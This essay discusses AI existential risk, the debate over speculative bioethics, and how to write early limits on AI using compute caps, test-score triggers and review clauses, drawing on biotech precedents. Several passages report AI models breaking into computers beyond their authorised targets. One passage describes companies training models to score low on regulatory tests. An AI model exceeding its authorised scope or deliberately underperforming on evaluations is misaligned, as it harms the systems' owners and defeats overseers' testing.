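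Those who would deal with present harms first are wary of a halt because it would also delay AI's benefits. By 2023, for example, AI had helped researchers find two new antibiotics, halicin and abaucin, that kill some resistant bacteria. They also doubt that a moratorium could stop advanced AI and spare narrow AI, since it may be impossible in practice to tell which research is dangerous. The review board that Yampolskiy and Fox proposed would have faced the same difficulty.

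To reduce the risk of extinction itself, Jecker and colleagues recommend ordinary hazard analysis, which treats risk as a product:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

The makers of a program that suggests treatments can reduce the hazard by correcting its errors, a hospital can reduce exposure by using it in fewer clinics, and doctors can make patients less vulnerable by checking its advice. Halving all three factors would cut the risk to an eighth. But if a superintelligence could kill everybody, the whole population would be exposed, and people might have few ways to make themselves less vulnerable. Nearly all the reduction would then have to come from making the machine safer or not building it. The formula therefore works well for most of the harms that concern Jecker and colleagues, but for extinction it supports the proposals they distrust.

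### A bioethics for several generations

The Journal of Medical Ethics printed several responses in December 2024. In *Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk and Equity*, Law, Syropoulos and Earp (2024) acknowledge that longtermism, taken to an extreme, might permit people to neglect or even kill many of those alive today for the sake of a larger number who might live later. They still want bioethicists to consider future people, and they propose a "multigenerational" bioethics that would weigh present needs together with future risks and draw on several ethical traditions.

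The two sides are closer than they appear in the exchange. Jecker and colleagues themselves cited African philosophies in which past, present and future generations belong to one community. They also thought that solidarity among people alive today might make them care more about their descendants.

There is some evidence that concern for present and future people goes together. *Intergenerational concern relates to constructive coping and emotional reactions to climate change* describes research in which people with longtermist beliefs also showed more moral concern than others for present-day outgroups. But a health ministry committed to weighing every generation's needs would still have to decide how much to spend on checking hospital software for bias and how much on preparing for machines that do not yet exist.

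### Does one fear crowd out another?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of extinction distracts people. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, except for a control group, which read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

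Participants then rated the dangers. The table shows how reading about existential risk changed their ratings. An asterisk marks results that were still statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

| What participants rated | February or May | June |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28* (February) | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* (February) | +0.12 |
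| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. The only sign of distraction was the fall of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in the larger June experiment. In June, participants in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

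This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint. However, the participants rated each danger separately, so they could worry more about one without worrying less about another. Parliaments, by contrast, have limited time for debate, and foundations have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the experiments as evidence about individuals and leaves open what happens to funding and regulators' attention.

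The evidence about institutions is mixed. In October 2023, after months of headlines about extinction, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. The following month, three of the four discussions of risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit were about catastrophic dangers. The organisers said other bodies were better placed to handle the rest. This division of labour may have been sensible, but it gave the distant dangers most of the attention at the meeting.

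Jecker thinks the search for clicks tempts reporters to emphasise distant disasters. Yet *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that news coverage focused more on tangible harms to society, such as misinformation, than academic research did. Campaigners may not gain much from fear of extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise public concern, and that campaigns centred on extinction have not mobilised people for long.

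Some present harms may be neglected for reasons unrelated to concern about extinction. *Brainrot* (2026) suggests that AI companies prioritize discrimination and hate speech partly because laws already cover them. Damage to users' mental health or thinking skills is harder to identify, so companies do less about it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the claim that talk of extinction attracts investment to AI and so worsens present harms. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and the investment may have caused much of the fear of extinction.

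Fear of superintelligent AI might instead draw concern away from problems other than AI. Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On artificial superintelligence and the problem of charismatic extinction threats*, fear that exciting stories about machines like Skynet, the villain of the *Terminator* films, lead people to worry too little about climate change. The ratings in the table are all about AI, so they cannot test this.

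Calling a danger a distraction also assumes that it matters less than something else. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which challenges leading arguments for existential risk from AI, points out that doubts about those arguments make work on poverty and global health relatively more attractive. *Big bang, low bar* responds to a *Nature* editorial that had urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday. Its title summarizes the opposing principle, that the bigger a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten and someone who puts it at one in a million will probably disagree about what counts as a distraction, however many experiments they read.

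A regulator can sometimes address present harms and existential risks with the same measure. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms can make existential risks worse. Jecker and colleagues give the example of conspiracy theories, which can help an infectious disease spread. Measures against misinformation would then serve both purposes, though a test for racial bias in lending would do little to prevent extinction.

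### The charge of speculation

Bioethicists had a similar argument about human enhancement long before ChatGPT. Rueda (2023) collects the complaints in *The ethics of doing human enhancement ethics*. Publications on enhancement had grown more in recent decades than those on any other subject in bioethics, and much of this work was about technologies that did not exist. The philosopher Armin Grunwald thought much of it was "pure speculation". Others objected that bioethicists were neglecting nearer problems with the same technologies, as well as hunger, war and preventable disease. Jonathan Moreno and Ruth Guyer accused bioethicists in 2004 of an obsession with "brave new fantasy technologies", fifteen years before Moreno called for a review of AI research.

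The philosopher Alfred Nordmann described a mistake he called the "if-and-then syndrome". A writer begins with something that might happen, describes what would follow, and then forgets the "if" and treats the consequences as needing attention at once. Suppose a harm depends on four developments, each of which has an even chance of happening once the previous ones have. The chance of all four is (1/2)^4, or about 6 per cent. That may well justify some precautions, but a writer who forgets the conditions will treat the harm as certain and ask for much more.

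Rueda, a philosopher at the University of Granada, replies that problems do not matter more just because they are happening now. A headache today is less worrying than advanced cancer a year from now. The comparison makes the future look easier to predict than it usually is, but Rueda accepts that uncertainty can be a reason to give a future problem less weight. Rueda also argues that emerging technologies will have most of their effects later, and that some ethicists can study them while others work on present problems.

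Rueda separates two ways of studying the future. Speculative ethics uses imaginary "what if" cases to test a principle. Persson and Savulescu's "God machine" is one example, and Rueda had invented another, a cheap and perfectly safe pill that makes people far more moral. Anticipatory ethics combines moral analysis with foresight. Its practitioners consult scientists, build several plausible scenarios and ask the people affected, hoping to influence how a technology develops. Rueda thinks speculation is useful for philosophical theory but can mislead policymakers. Anticipation can cause needless alarm or make one possible future look inevitable.

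A panel of experts can produce a baseless scenario even with a respectable method. Before building a rule on a prediction, a legislator could ask whether it describes a route from existing technology to the harm, with some estimate of how likely each step is. The prediction should also include something that people would observe along the way, so that they can discover early if it is wrong. Finally, it should affect a decision that somebody has to make now. If waiting for better evidence would have few drawbacks, people should probably wait.

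The God machine fails this test, although it is still useful in arguments about freedom. Agar's post-persons also do badly, because he holds that ordinary people could not tell where the threshold for a higher moral status lies. Bill Joy's forecast of molecular assemblers within twenty years was wrong, but it was useful in that it named a machine and a date. When the date passed without the machine, people had a reason to worry less about nanotechnology. Good's prediction that machines would help to design better machines can also be checked, by measuring how much AI research machines do.

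### Bioethicists take up extinction

While this argument continued, extinction was becoming a more ordinary subject for bioethicists. The Center for the Study of Bioethics in Belgrade organised a conference on "Existential Threats and Other Disasters" with the Hastings Center and the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, held in Budva, Montenegro, on 30 and 31 May 2024, according to its *Special Issue of JEET*. Both critics of the subject and enthusiasts were involved. Jecker and colleagues planned to present a version of their paper there, and Ravitsky co-wrote the special issue's editorial, *Preventing Existential Risks and Other Disasters* (Singer, Rakić and colleagues, 2025).

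That issue included Agar and Vilaça's warning about charismatic threats and an article on whether incomprehensible extraterrestrial minds would be a risk or an opportunity. Nordmann might have objected to the second article.

In August 2025 the American Medical Association's journal of ethics devoted an issue to human extinction and health care. Its editor, the medical student Devin Kellis, asked whether clinicians have a special obligation to help humanity survive, and whether that obligation would conflict with their traditional codes. A doctor's usual duty is to the patient being treated, so time spent campaigning against a distant danger needs justification. Kellis argued that global threats are real and neglected, and that health professionals have the public standing to address them. The issue partly answered Torres's complaint that bioethicists had not examined extinction properly.

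Kellis distrusts longtermism, partly because of its history. Some earlier thinkers who worried about humanity's survival also wanted to breed better people. After the Second World War, the British physician C. P. Blacker proposed using eugenics to produce more intelligent managers of nuclear competition. Kellis sees a similar danger in people who want to prevent extinction so that "superior" posthumans can colonise space, and prefers the example of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which tried to protect people who were already alive.

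This history is a reason to ask whose future a campaign is meant to protect, but it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. Someone could reject every transhumanist hope and still want a halt. Kellis's position seems workable because a hospital or medical association can likewise support measures against extinction for the sake of its present patients, without taking a view on trillions of possible people.

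### Is it still speculation?

At the end of November 2025, some critics still confidently called AI risk speculative. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) of the University of Tunis examined the usual extinction scenario: an intelligence explosion, then superintelligence, then machines whose goals are lethally different from ours. El Louadi concluded that none of the prerequisites had appeared.

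A year later, Good's loop has partly begun, though people still direct the work, and AI now surpasses the best human experts on some tasks. The possibility of a machine that improves its successors is now a poor example of Nordmann's syndrome, because much of the "if" has happened.

The last step in the argument, from AI doing damage to AI killing everyone, is still mostly inference. The break-ins by OpenAI's models in July 2026 showed that AI can do damage outside its makers' control. But as recently as June 2026, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* disputed the argument that advanced machines will try to take power. That argument is about what machines would aim for, and a machine's proof of a theorem shows only what it can do. Jecker and colleagues wrote in 2024 that forecasts of extinction from AI could not draw on empirical evidence. Researchers now have some evidence about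 the early steps but very little about the last one.

Enhancement has had no year comparable to AI's, and post-persons remain as hypothetical as when Agar described them. A legislator who rejects the objection that AI's risks are speculative could still accept it for radical enhancement.

AI progress in 2026 also made present harms more urgent, because more people now depend on AI for advice and work, and it made present and distant harms harder to tell apart. In 2024, a regulator who wanted to deal with present harms first could have started with bias, privacy and misinformation. That regulator would now have to include AI systems that, without their makers' permission, break into computers, and would need some of the testing and containment that people worried about superintelligence have been asking for.

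## Can a rule be written before the capability exists?

A regulator who wants to contain AI systems that break into computers can study real cases, but people who want to limit superintelligence or radical enhancement need a rule for something nobody has observed. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in 1980 that waiting for better evidence can make a technology harder to control, because it is often entrenched by the time its harms are clear.

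### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology*, Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but do not yet know enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time they do, companies and customers depend on it, and control has become slow and expensive. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* quotes his summary: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Edward Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives the example of cars. Manufacturers put millions of polluting cars on the road before governments made them clean up the exhaust.

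Both sides of the dispute about early limits can use this argument. Pinker objects to regulating "speculative harms" because regulators know too little early on, while Moreno, who worries about recalls, fears that regulators will be able to do too little later.

Collingridge thought control was possible. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that scholars often cite his dilemma but seldom mention his remedies. His main advice was to make decisions that are easy to correct. He thought people should keep several technical options open, prefer technologies whose faults show up quickly and cost little to fix, and avoid choices they cannot make in small steps. He distrusted projects with long lead times, very large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power and the space shuttle. He also thought competition made correction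 harder, because rivals rush to develop one option and stop looking for others.

Frontier AI has high capital costs, specialised infrastructure and competition between developers, so Collingridge would probably have worried about it. But his advice to favour decisions that can be corrected later also applies to restrictions, and a permanent ban with no procedure for lifting it is hard to correct.

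Parson, who teaches environmental law at the University of California, Los Angeles, thinks the dilemma is much worse for some technologies than for others. Regulators have coped fairly well when a new machine did harm in a familiar way, as when a new engine gave off the same kind of exhaust as older ones. They had more trouble when scientists first had to discover how the harm occurred, as with chlorofluorocarbons and the ozone layer. They also struggle when the harm depends on how people respond to a technology. Parson's example is genetic enhancement of children, which might start an arms race between parents. Loosely defined technologies are also hard to regulate, and here Parson's example is AI, a term that covers many different activities. A rule about "AI" may therefore cover harmless work and miss dangerous work.

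By Parson's account, lawmakers are fairly well placed to write rules about AI systems that hack, because hackers have exploited software flaws for decades. Rules about losing control of a superintelligence would be difficult to write in all the ways Parson lists, because the harm would be new, the technology is loosely defined, and how it happened would depend partly on how people had chosen to use the machine.

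### The anticipatory gap

Even a legislator who could foresee every effect of a technology would not know what later generations will think of them. Rueda, Segers and colleagues call this the "anticipatory gap" in *Anticipatory gaps challenge the public governance of heritable human genome editing* (2024). Technology can change moral views. The contraceptive pill changed sexual morality by separating sex from reproduction, and mechanical ventilation changed how doctors and lawyers define death.

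People object less to a practice once it is common, as happened with IVF. In experiments, people minded an enhancement less when they thought of it as normal. Most respondents in international surveys currently support gene editing to treat disease but reject it for enhancement, though attitudes in some Asian countries are more favourable. Some objections may simply be a preference for the way things are.

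Rueda and colleagues take no position on whether genome editing is right. People can come to accept a practice because they have got used to it, which does not show that it is harmless. They may also regret a technology they can no longer easily give up, as many now regret depending on petrol cars. If nearly all parents edited their embryos, those who refused might face stigma.

The gap is a serious problem for a treaty like the one Annas and colleagues drafted, because it would bind people born long afterwards. It matters less for AI if superintelligence is only a few years away, since most of the people affected are alive now and can be asked. It also matters less if the danger is extinction, which would leave no later generation to disagree.

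### When an early limit pays

A simple decision rule shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a legislature can either adopt a limit now or wait until it knows more. The choice depends on four quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the capability arrives before a later rule could take effect.
- *r* is the share of the harm that the early limit would prevent.
- *L* is the harm to expect if the capability arrives with no rule in place.
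- *C* is the cost of the limit, including the benefits it delays.

On average, the limit prevents harm worth p × r × L, so it pays if

p·r·L > C, or equivalently p > C / (r·L).

Suppose L is 1,000 and C is 10, in the same unit. If the limit would prevent a fifth of the harm (r = 0.2), it is worthwhile whenever the probability p that the capability arrives is above 10/200, or 5 per cent. If it would prevent only a fiftieth (r = 0.02), p must be above 10/20, or 50 per cent. If r is below 0.01, the limit is not worthwhile even if the capability is certain to arrive.

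People disagree about p partly because they disagree about how fast technology will advance. The scientist who gave Bess the cave man comparison thought p was tiny. Bess replied that innovation had sped up. Science, engineering and technology employed 0.03 per cent of American workers in 1850, 1.1 per cent in 1950 and 4.2 per cent in 2001. But p also depends on how fast governments work. The European Union took more than three years to turn its proposal for an AI Act into law. Governments may therefore have enough time to wait if a capability is four years away, but they don't if it is only two years away.

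Vinge's objection was about how much a limit would reduce the risk. If a ban only ensures that someone else develops the technology first, it barely reduces the risk, and could increase it if that developer is more careless. In that case no forecast, however alarming, would justify the limit. Campaigners for a halt reply that a treaty would make a limit more effective, and Sparrow thinks limits would be fairly effective for enhancements that need a surgeon.

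L is an average over everything that might happen once the capability exists. People who doubt that advanced machines would seek power put L low, while people who count trillions of future lives can put it so high that almost any p would be enough. Pinker and Bostrom include in C the patients who die waiting for a cure, and Dean Ball would include the danger of a government monopoly. Both L and C also depend on what people value, so the anticipatory gap affects them.

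The rule leaves out the option of preparing now and acting later. It also treats r and C as fixed, although they depend heavily on how the law is drafted. r is low if the limit misses the dangerous projects, and C is high if it covers many harmless ones.

### One rule with three triggers

Take a rule that says nobody may do a certain thing without a licence from a national AI regulator. The drafter has to specify an observable fact, or trigger, that brings the rule into force. It could be an activity, an input or a capability:

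| Trigger | A licence is needed for | What an inspector would check |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Research that may lead to AGI | The purpose and likely results of a project |
| Input | Training a model with more than 10^25 operations | Records from the chips |
| Capability | Developing a model further once it scores above 50% on a named test | The score |

The activity trigger applies earliest, which is what people who fear a sudden leap want. In late 2026 it would cover every project at the leading laboratories, but its limits would be hard to define. Better chips, a faster way to multiply matrices, or a student's paper on how models store memories may each lead to AGI, and the word "may" sets no minimum probability. An inspector would have to judge what a project might eventually produce, and review boards would face the same difficulty in separating narrow AI from general AI. Companies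 would also learn to describe their work differently. Parson recalls that researchers easily evaded clumsy attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research.

This version therefore has a high C and an uncertain r. A rule triggered by an activity works much better when the activity is a single recognisable act, such as starting a pregnancy with a modified embryo. The nearest equivalent in AI is probably letting a model design its successor without human approval, though people can still disagree about what counts as approval.

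### A cap on computing power

In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2024), an essay first circulated in 2023, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, proposed hard limits on the total computing used to train a model and on how fast it runs. He argued that computing power is a good trigger for regulation because more of it reliably makes models more capable, auditors can count it, and the necessary chips are scarce and made by a handful of companies. The best consumer graphics card of the time would have needed about a thousand years to perform 10^25 operations. Collingridge thought that expensive infrastructure makes a technology hard to correct, but such infrastructure also makes the technology easy to find.

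Aguirre described how governments might enforce the cap. The United States would first ask companies to stop any training run above it. Within a year or so, companies would have to register runs above a hundredth of the cap, and chip makers would have to build in a control so that large clusters of chips needed regular permission to keep working. The countries that make advanced chips would then set up a United Nations agency that could refuse permission, lower the cap if algorithms improved, or raise it if developers could guarantee safety.

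No government has adopted a cap of this kind, but several have used computing power to decide which companies have extra duties. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's 2025 law on frontier models uses 10^26. A company above either threshold must assess dangers and report serious incidents, but it can keep training. President Biden's 2023 executive order also required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

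Companies rarely publish how much computing they use to train their models, but GPT-4, released in 2023, probably took more than 10^25 operations, so the frontier models of late 2026 almost certainly did too. The sample rule would have required licences for them, and a cap at that level would have banned them.

Aguirre thought humanity would lose surprisingly little under a cap, because smaller models could specialise, use one another as tools and provide nearly all the benefits people really want, and the rest could come later. That was easier to believe in early 2024, before frontier models had solved famous problems in mathematics. Nobody knows how long smaller models would have taken to solve them.

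A fixed cap also goes out of date. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computing needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If language models improved at the same rate, after three years a training run at the cap would achieve what once took about 16 times as much computing (2.5³ ≈ 15.6). The agency could keep lowering the cap, but then it would have to supervise more and more companies. The price of computing also falls by around 30 per cent a year, so the limits would eventually apply to ordinary equipment.

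### A test score

A capability trigger is meant to measure what people are worried about. ARC-AGI-3 is a plausible candidate. It is a set of simple game-like environments with no instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, designed it to measure the gap between current AI and AGI. People can solve all of the environments, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

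If a legislature had adopted the 50 per cent trigger when ARC Prize launched the test on 25 March 2026, the trigger would have looked cautious but far from being reached. The table gives scores on the standard setup, including the November figure that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted from ARC Prize.

| 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Frontier models at launch | Under 1% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
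| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |

The rule would have come into force after little more than five months. A regulator watching the scores would have had perhaps two months' warning, since the record in July was at first only 7.8 per cent. That month, Alberto extended the trend in a newsletter, *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, and expected models to master the test by the end of the year. GPT-6 Astra did so on 3 September, scoring 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's own setup.

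The difference between 62.7 and 99.9 per cent comes from the software around the model. ARC Prize's standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's setup also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long histories. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6 per cent at medium effort and 54.8 per cent at high effort, so the effort setting would determine whether the model was exempt or covered. These differences are also a problem for Aguirre's limits, because none of them required more training. His limit on running speed would not stop a model from reasoning for longer.

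A regulator should probably test with the strongest setup available, because customers and thieves will use it too. But somebody may build a stronger one a month after the test.

Companies can also train for a test. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and may have trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private collection of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less on its predecessor and only tied with two rivals. At present, companies want high scores. OpenAI objected to the 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and, according to The Decoder, claimed that the model beat Opus 5 with two more settings switched on. If a score of 50 per cent required a company to apply for a licence, the company would have a reason to stay just below it. It could probably train a model to do badly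 at these games without losing customers. The regulator would therefore need several secret tests.

The trigger could also cover the wrong systems. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won that year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56 per cent, using a system that anyone can download and run offline. That is slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's standard score, though the conditions may have differed. The system would need a licence, even though one built to win a puzzle competition is unlikely to threaten anybody.

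A test of dangerous abilities, such as hacking or designing pathogens, would make more sense. Even then, choosing the threshold would give a few experts a lot of power. Genus and Stirling recall what Collingridge called the "Kehoe problem", after the main authority on lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure.

Some useful tests are written only after something goes wrong. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI wrote one that checks whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its usual safeguards, and that the model GPT-6 Astra never did. That looks like progress, but no legislature could have put the test into law before the break-in.

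A test of a finished model also comes too late to prevent its training. The result can only determine what happens next, such as whether the company may sell the model or use it to build another.

### Arguing about AGI after it has arrived

Moreno chose the word "emergent" for human-level AI because he expected people to keep arguing about whether it had arrived even after it had. GPT-6 Astra is a good occasion for that argument. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI declared the AGI era based on the 99.9 per cent figure.

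ARC Prize did not agree that its test had shown this. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, just as efficiently. Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels, which is impressive evidence of efficiency. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the world. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economic work, and that OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, which tests such work. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a definition under which Astra would have to match a well-educated adult in ten separate abilities.

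If a law took effect "when AGI arrives," a developer could pick the most demanding definition of AGI and keep working while the government tried to prove that its own definition was better. The law would therefore be more likely to lead to a lawsuit than to stop the project. Moreno's worry seems to be a decisive objection to this kind of trigger.

Disagreement over what counts as AGI is much less of a problem for a law that never mentions AGI. If the trigger is a number of operations or a score, the regulator can act even while people disagree about whether Astra is AGI. People still have to argue about which number to use, but they can do so before any company has a finished product at stake. The drawback is that legislators have to choose before they know which abilities will matter.

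### Planning for several futures

Scenario planning is meant to help with choices of this kind. The oil company Shell developed a version in the 1960s. In *Researching the future*, Selin, Lambert and colleagues (2023) tried scenario planning on human genome editing. They interviewed 30 experts from science, law, ethics, business and civic groups, and made a deck of 52 cards, each describing a force that might shape the technology. At a two-day online workshop, participants added their own forces and voted on which were most important and most uncertain. They then made a grid from two of the uncertainties and wrote a story about how the world might arrive at each part of it. The stories had to be plausible, but not necessarily likely or desirable.

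A regulator could use such a grid to test a draft rule. For a computing cap, two obvious uncertainties are whether powerful models stay expensive to train and whether a few companies go on making all the best chips:

| | Few chip makers | Many chip makers |
|---|---|---|
| **Training stays expensive** | The cap works | Inspectors miss some training runs |
| **Training becomes cheap** | The agency has to keep lowering the cap | The cap fails |

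The grid contains no probabilities, so the drafter cannot get p from it. But the drafter can learn from it that the agency needs the power to lower the cap, and which signs would warn that the cap is about to fail.

Selin and colleagues chose the method partly because of complaints about earlier bioethical forecasting. Critics said bioethicists ignored whether a technology was feasible, turned to regulation before asking what people wanted from the technology, and consulted the public too late. The cards and interviews help with feasibility. But the participants were experts, and the interviewees all came from the United States and Western Europe, so the exercise did little to consult the public.

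Another project could not produce any rules through foresight. Douglas and Stemerding brought 20 policymakers, scientists, ethicists and others to Brussels in March 2011, as they report in *Challenges for the European governance of synthetic biology for human health* (2014). They had drawn up tables for matching future medical uses of engineered organisms, such as bacteria that invade cancer cells, with ethical problems, and those problems with the available laws and codes. The participants could not usefully connect the uses, problems and rules. The uses were decades away, and most of the problems were familiar from other kinds of biotechnology.

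Douglas and Stemerding made recommendations about the present instead, such as developing better ways to assess the risks of cells with several new traits. Their experience is good evidence against writing detailed rules for something like post-persons. It is weaker evidence about AI, because someone drafting rules in late 2026 can test systems that already do part of what people fear.

### Rules that expire and rules that wait

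If nobody can get a rule right the first time, it should at least be easy to change. To stop temporary moratoriums from turning into permanent bans, Rueda and colleagues recommend "sunset clauses", under which a law lapses on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A review clause is weaker because it makes officials reconsider the law but leaves it in force if they do nothing. Parson wants regulators to be able to tighten early controls as well as loosen them, and would give technically competent agencies some power to redefine what the controls cover. He admits that this would shift authority from elected bodies to experts.

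A sunset clause lowers C, because a needless limit eventually ends, but it can also lower r. A divided legislature may let a limit lapse just before it is needed, and companies know when to lobby. For an irreversible danger, a review clause seems safer. Either clause needs dates that suit the technology. A review every two years would have missed the whole rise of ARC-AGI-3 scores from almost zero to nearly perfect.

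Legislators can also pass a conditional rule now that restricts nothing until a trigger is met. This should appeal to people who disagree about p. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a century away can vote for the rule and expect it never to take effect. With a perfect trigger, the limit would impose C only if the capability was coming, so p would appear on both sides of the inequality and cancel out. The limit would be worthwhile whenever r·L was greater than C.

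Real triggers are not perfect. Suppose a trigger has a 50 per cent chance of working in time if the capability is coming, and a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm if it is not. With L = 1,000, C = 10 and r = 0.02, the average harm prevented is 0.5 × p × 20 = 10p, and the average cost is 10 × (0.5p + 0.1(1 − p)) = 4p + 1. The conditional rule is worthwhile if 10p > 4p + 1, so p has to be above about 17 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for an immediate limit.

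People who are nearly sure the capability is coming will still want the immediate limit. If p is 0.9 and r is 0.2, limiting now is worth 180 − 10 = 170, while the conditional rule is worth only about 85 because it fails half the time. This may explain why people who expect superintelligence soon ask for a halt now rather than a promise to stop later.

AI companies already have rules that take effect when a model reaches a certain capability. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* reports that GPT-6 Astra reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety standards, and that the company said it would restrict requests that could lead to advanced attacks. The rule had an effect, but OpenAI wrote it, ran the tests and decided the response. The company released the model the same day to a limited set of organisations and planned to open it to paying customers within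 days. A law could use the same kind of trigger but give those decisions to someone else.

A rule could also combine a computing threshold with capability tests. A company that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to let outsiders test it during training. If the model did too well on any of several secret tests of hacking or AI research, the company could not use it to develop a successor until the regulator had examined it. The threshold would determine only which models get tested, so it would matter less if the number was somewhat wrong. The rule would probably have covered the leading laboratories in 2026 but not the competitors in a puzzle contest. It would miss a dangerous model that somebody made with little computing power by modifying an existing one, unless the law also counted the computing that went into the original. It would also miss a developer who did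 not report the training run.

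## Have early limits on research held?

AI offers little evidence about whether researchers obey early limits and governments keep them, because no government has yet capped how capable a model may become. Both sides of the dispute therefore argue from biology. Since 1974 biologists have faced calls for early limits on recombinant DNA, human cloning, heritable genome editing and, most recently, mirror life.

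A limit on research can look successful just because nobody is able to break it. The stricter test is whether people who could have broken it chose not to.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and insert it into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to give *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents. Colleagues pointed out that the bacteria might escape and infect people, and Berg postponed the experiment.

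In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones. They wanted the halt to last until someone had assessed the hazards or found a way to contain them. Genetic Literacy Project's *In 1974, genetic engineers called for a moratorium on potentially dangerous technology* describes the letter as a first in the history of science.

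The halt had no legal force, but no breach has come to light. It lasted about seven months, until February 1975, when some 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and agreed that most of the work could resume. They matched the precautions to the estimated danger. The riskier experiments needed sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and a few, such as copying genes from the most dangerous microbes, still had to wait. The Mint newspaper column *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* wrongly places the moratorium after the conference.

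In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these precautions into guidelines for everyone it funded. Private companies did not have to follow them, though most promised to. The NIH began to relax the guidelines within three years, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no special approval.

By then, nobody had fallen ill from engineered bacteria, and tests suggested that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived badly in the human gut. The research could also make money. Genentech produced human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and diabetics could buy it from 1982. In 1977, scientists in San Francisco who were racing competitors to copy a rat's insulin gene had used a carrier molecule that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the material and started again with an approved carrier.

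Asilomar passes the stricter test, since many laboratories could have done the postponed experiments. But the scientists gave up only a few months' work, and they decided themselves when to resume it. The organisers also left biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people off the agenda, the topics many outsiders cared about. As the Genetic Literacy Project observes, a fairly specific concern soon took the place of a range of political, social and even spiritual worries, and the same thing happened after the 2023 letter asking for a pause in AI.

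### Human cloning

Cloning is the only one of these cases in which governments tried to negotiate a worldwide treaty. The foreign ministers of France and Germany began the effort in June 2001, four years after scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep. They wanted to ban only reproductive cloning, meaning cloning to make a baby, because no government defended it. According to *Arbitrage, Bioethics, and Cloning* (Isasi and Annas, 2003), the two countries argued that a single sentence could express the ban, that the forbidden act would be easy to identify and punish, and that treaties on other genetic techniques could follow. Rosario Isasi and George Annas had a stake in the outcome because they had helped draft the stricter species treaty of 2002.

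Spain and the Philippines backed the American demand that the treaty also ban cloning embryos for research. The three countries argued that a partial ban would make research cloning look acceptable. Several countries offered compromises:

- Mexico proposed a temporary halt to all human cloning while the negotiations continued.
- The Netherlands proposed a permanent ban on reproductive cloning and a ban of up to five years on research cloning.
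- South Korea proposed optional rules on research cloning, which each country could accept or refuse.
- France and Germany eventually suggested that every country should have to ban, suspend or regulate research cloning, whichever it preferred.

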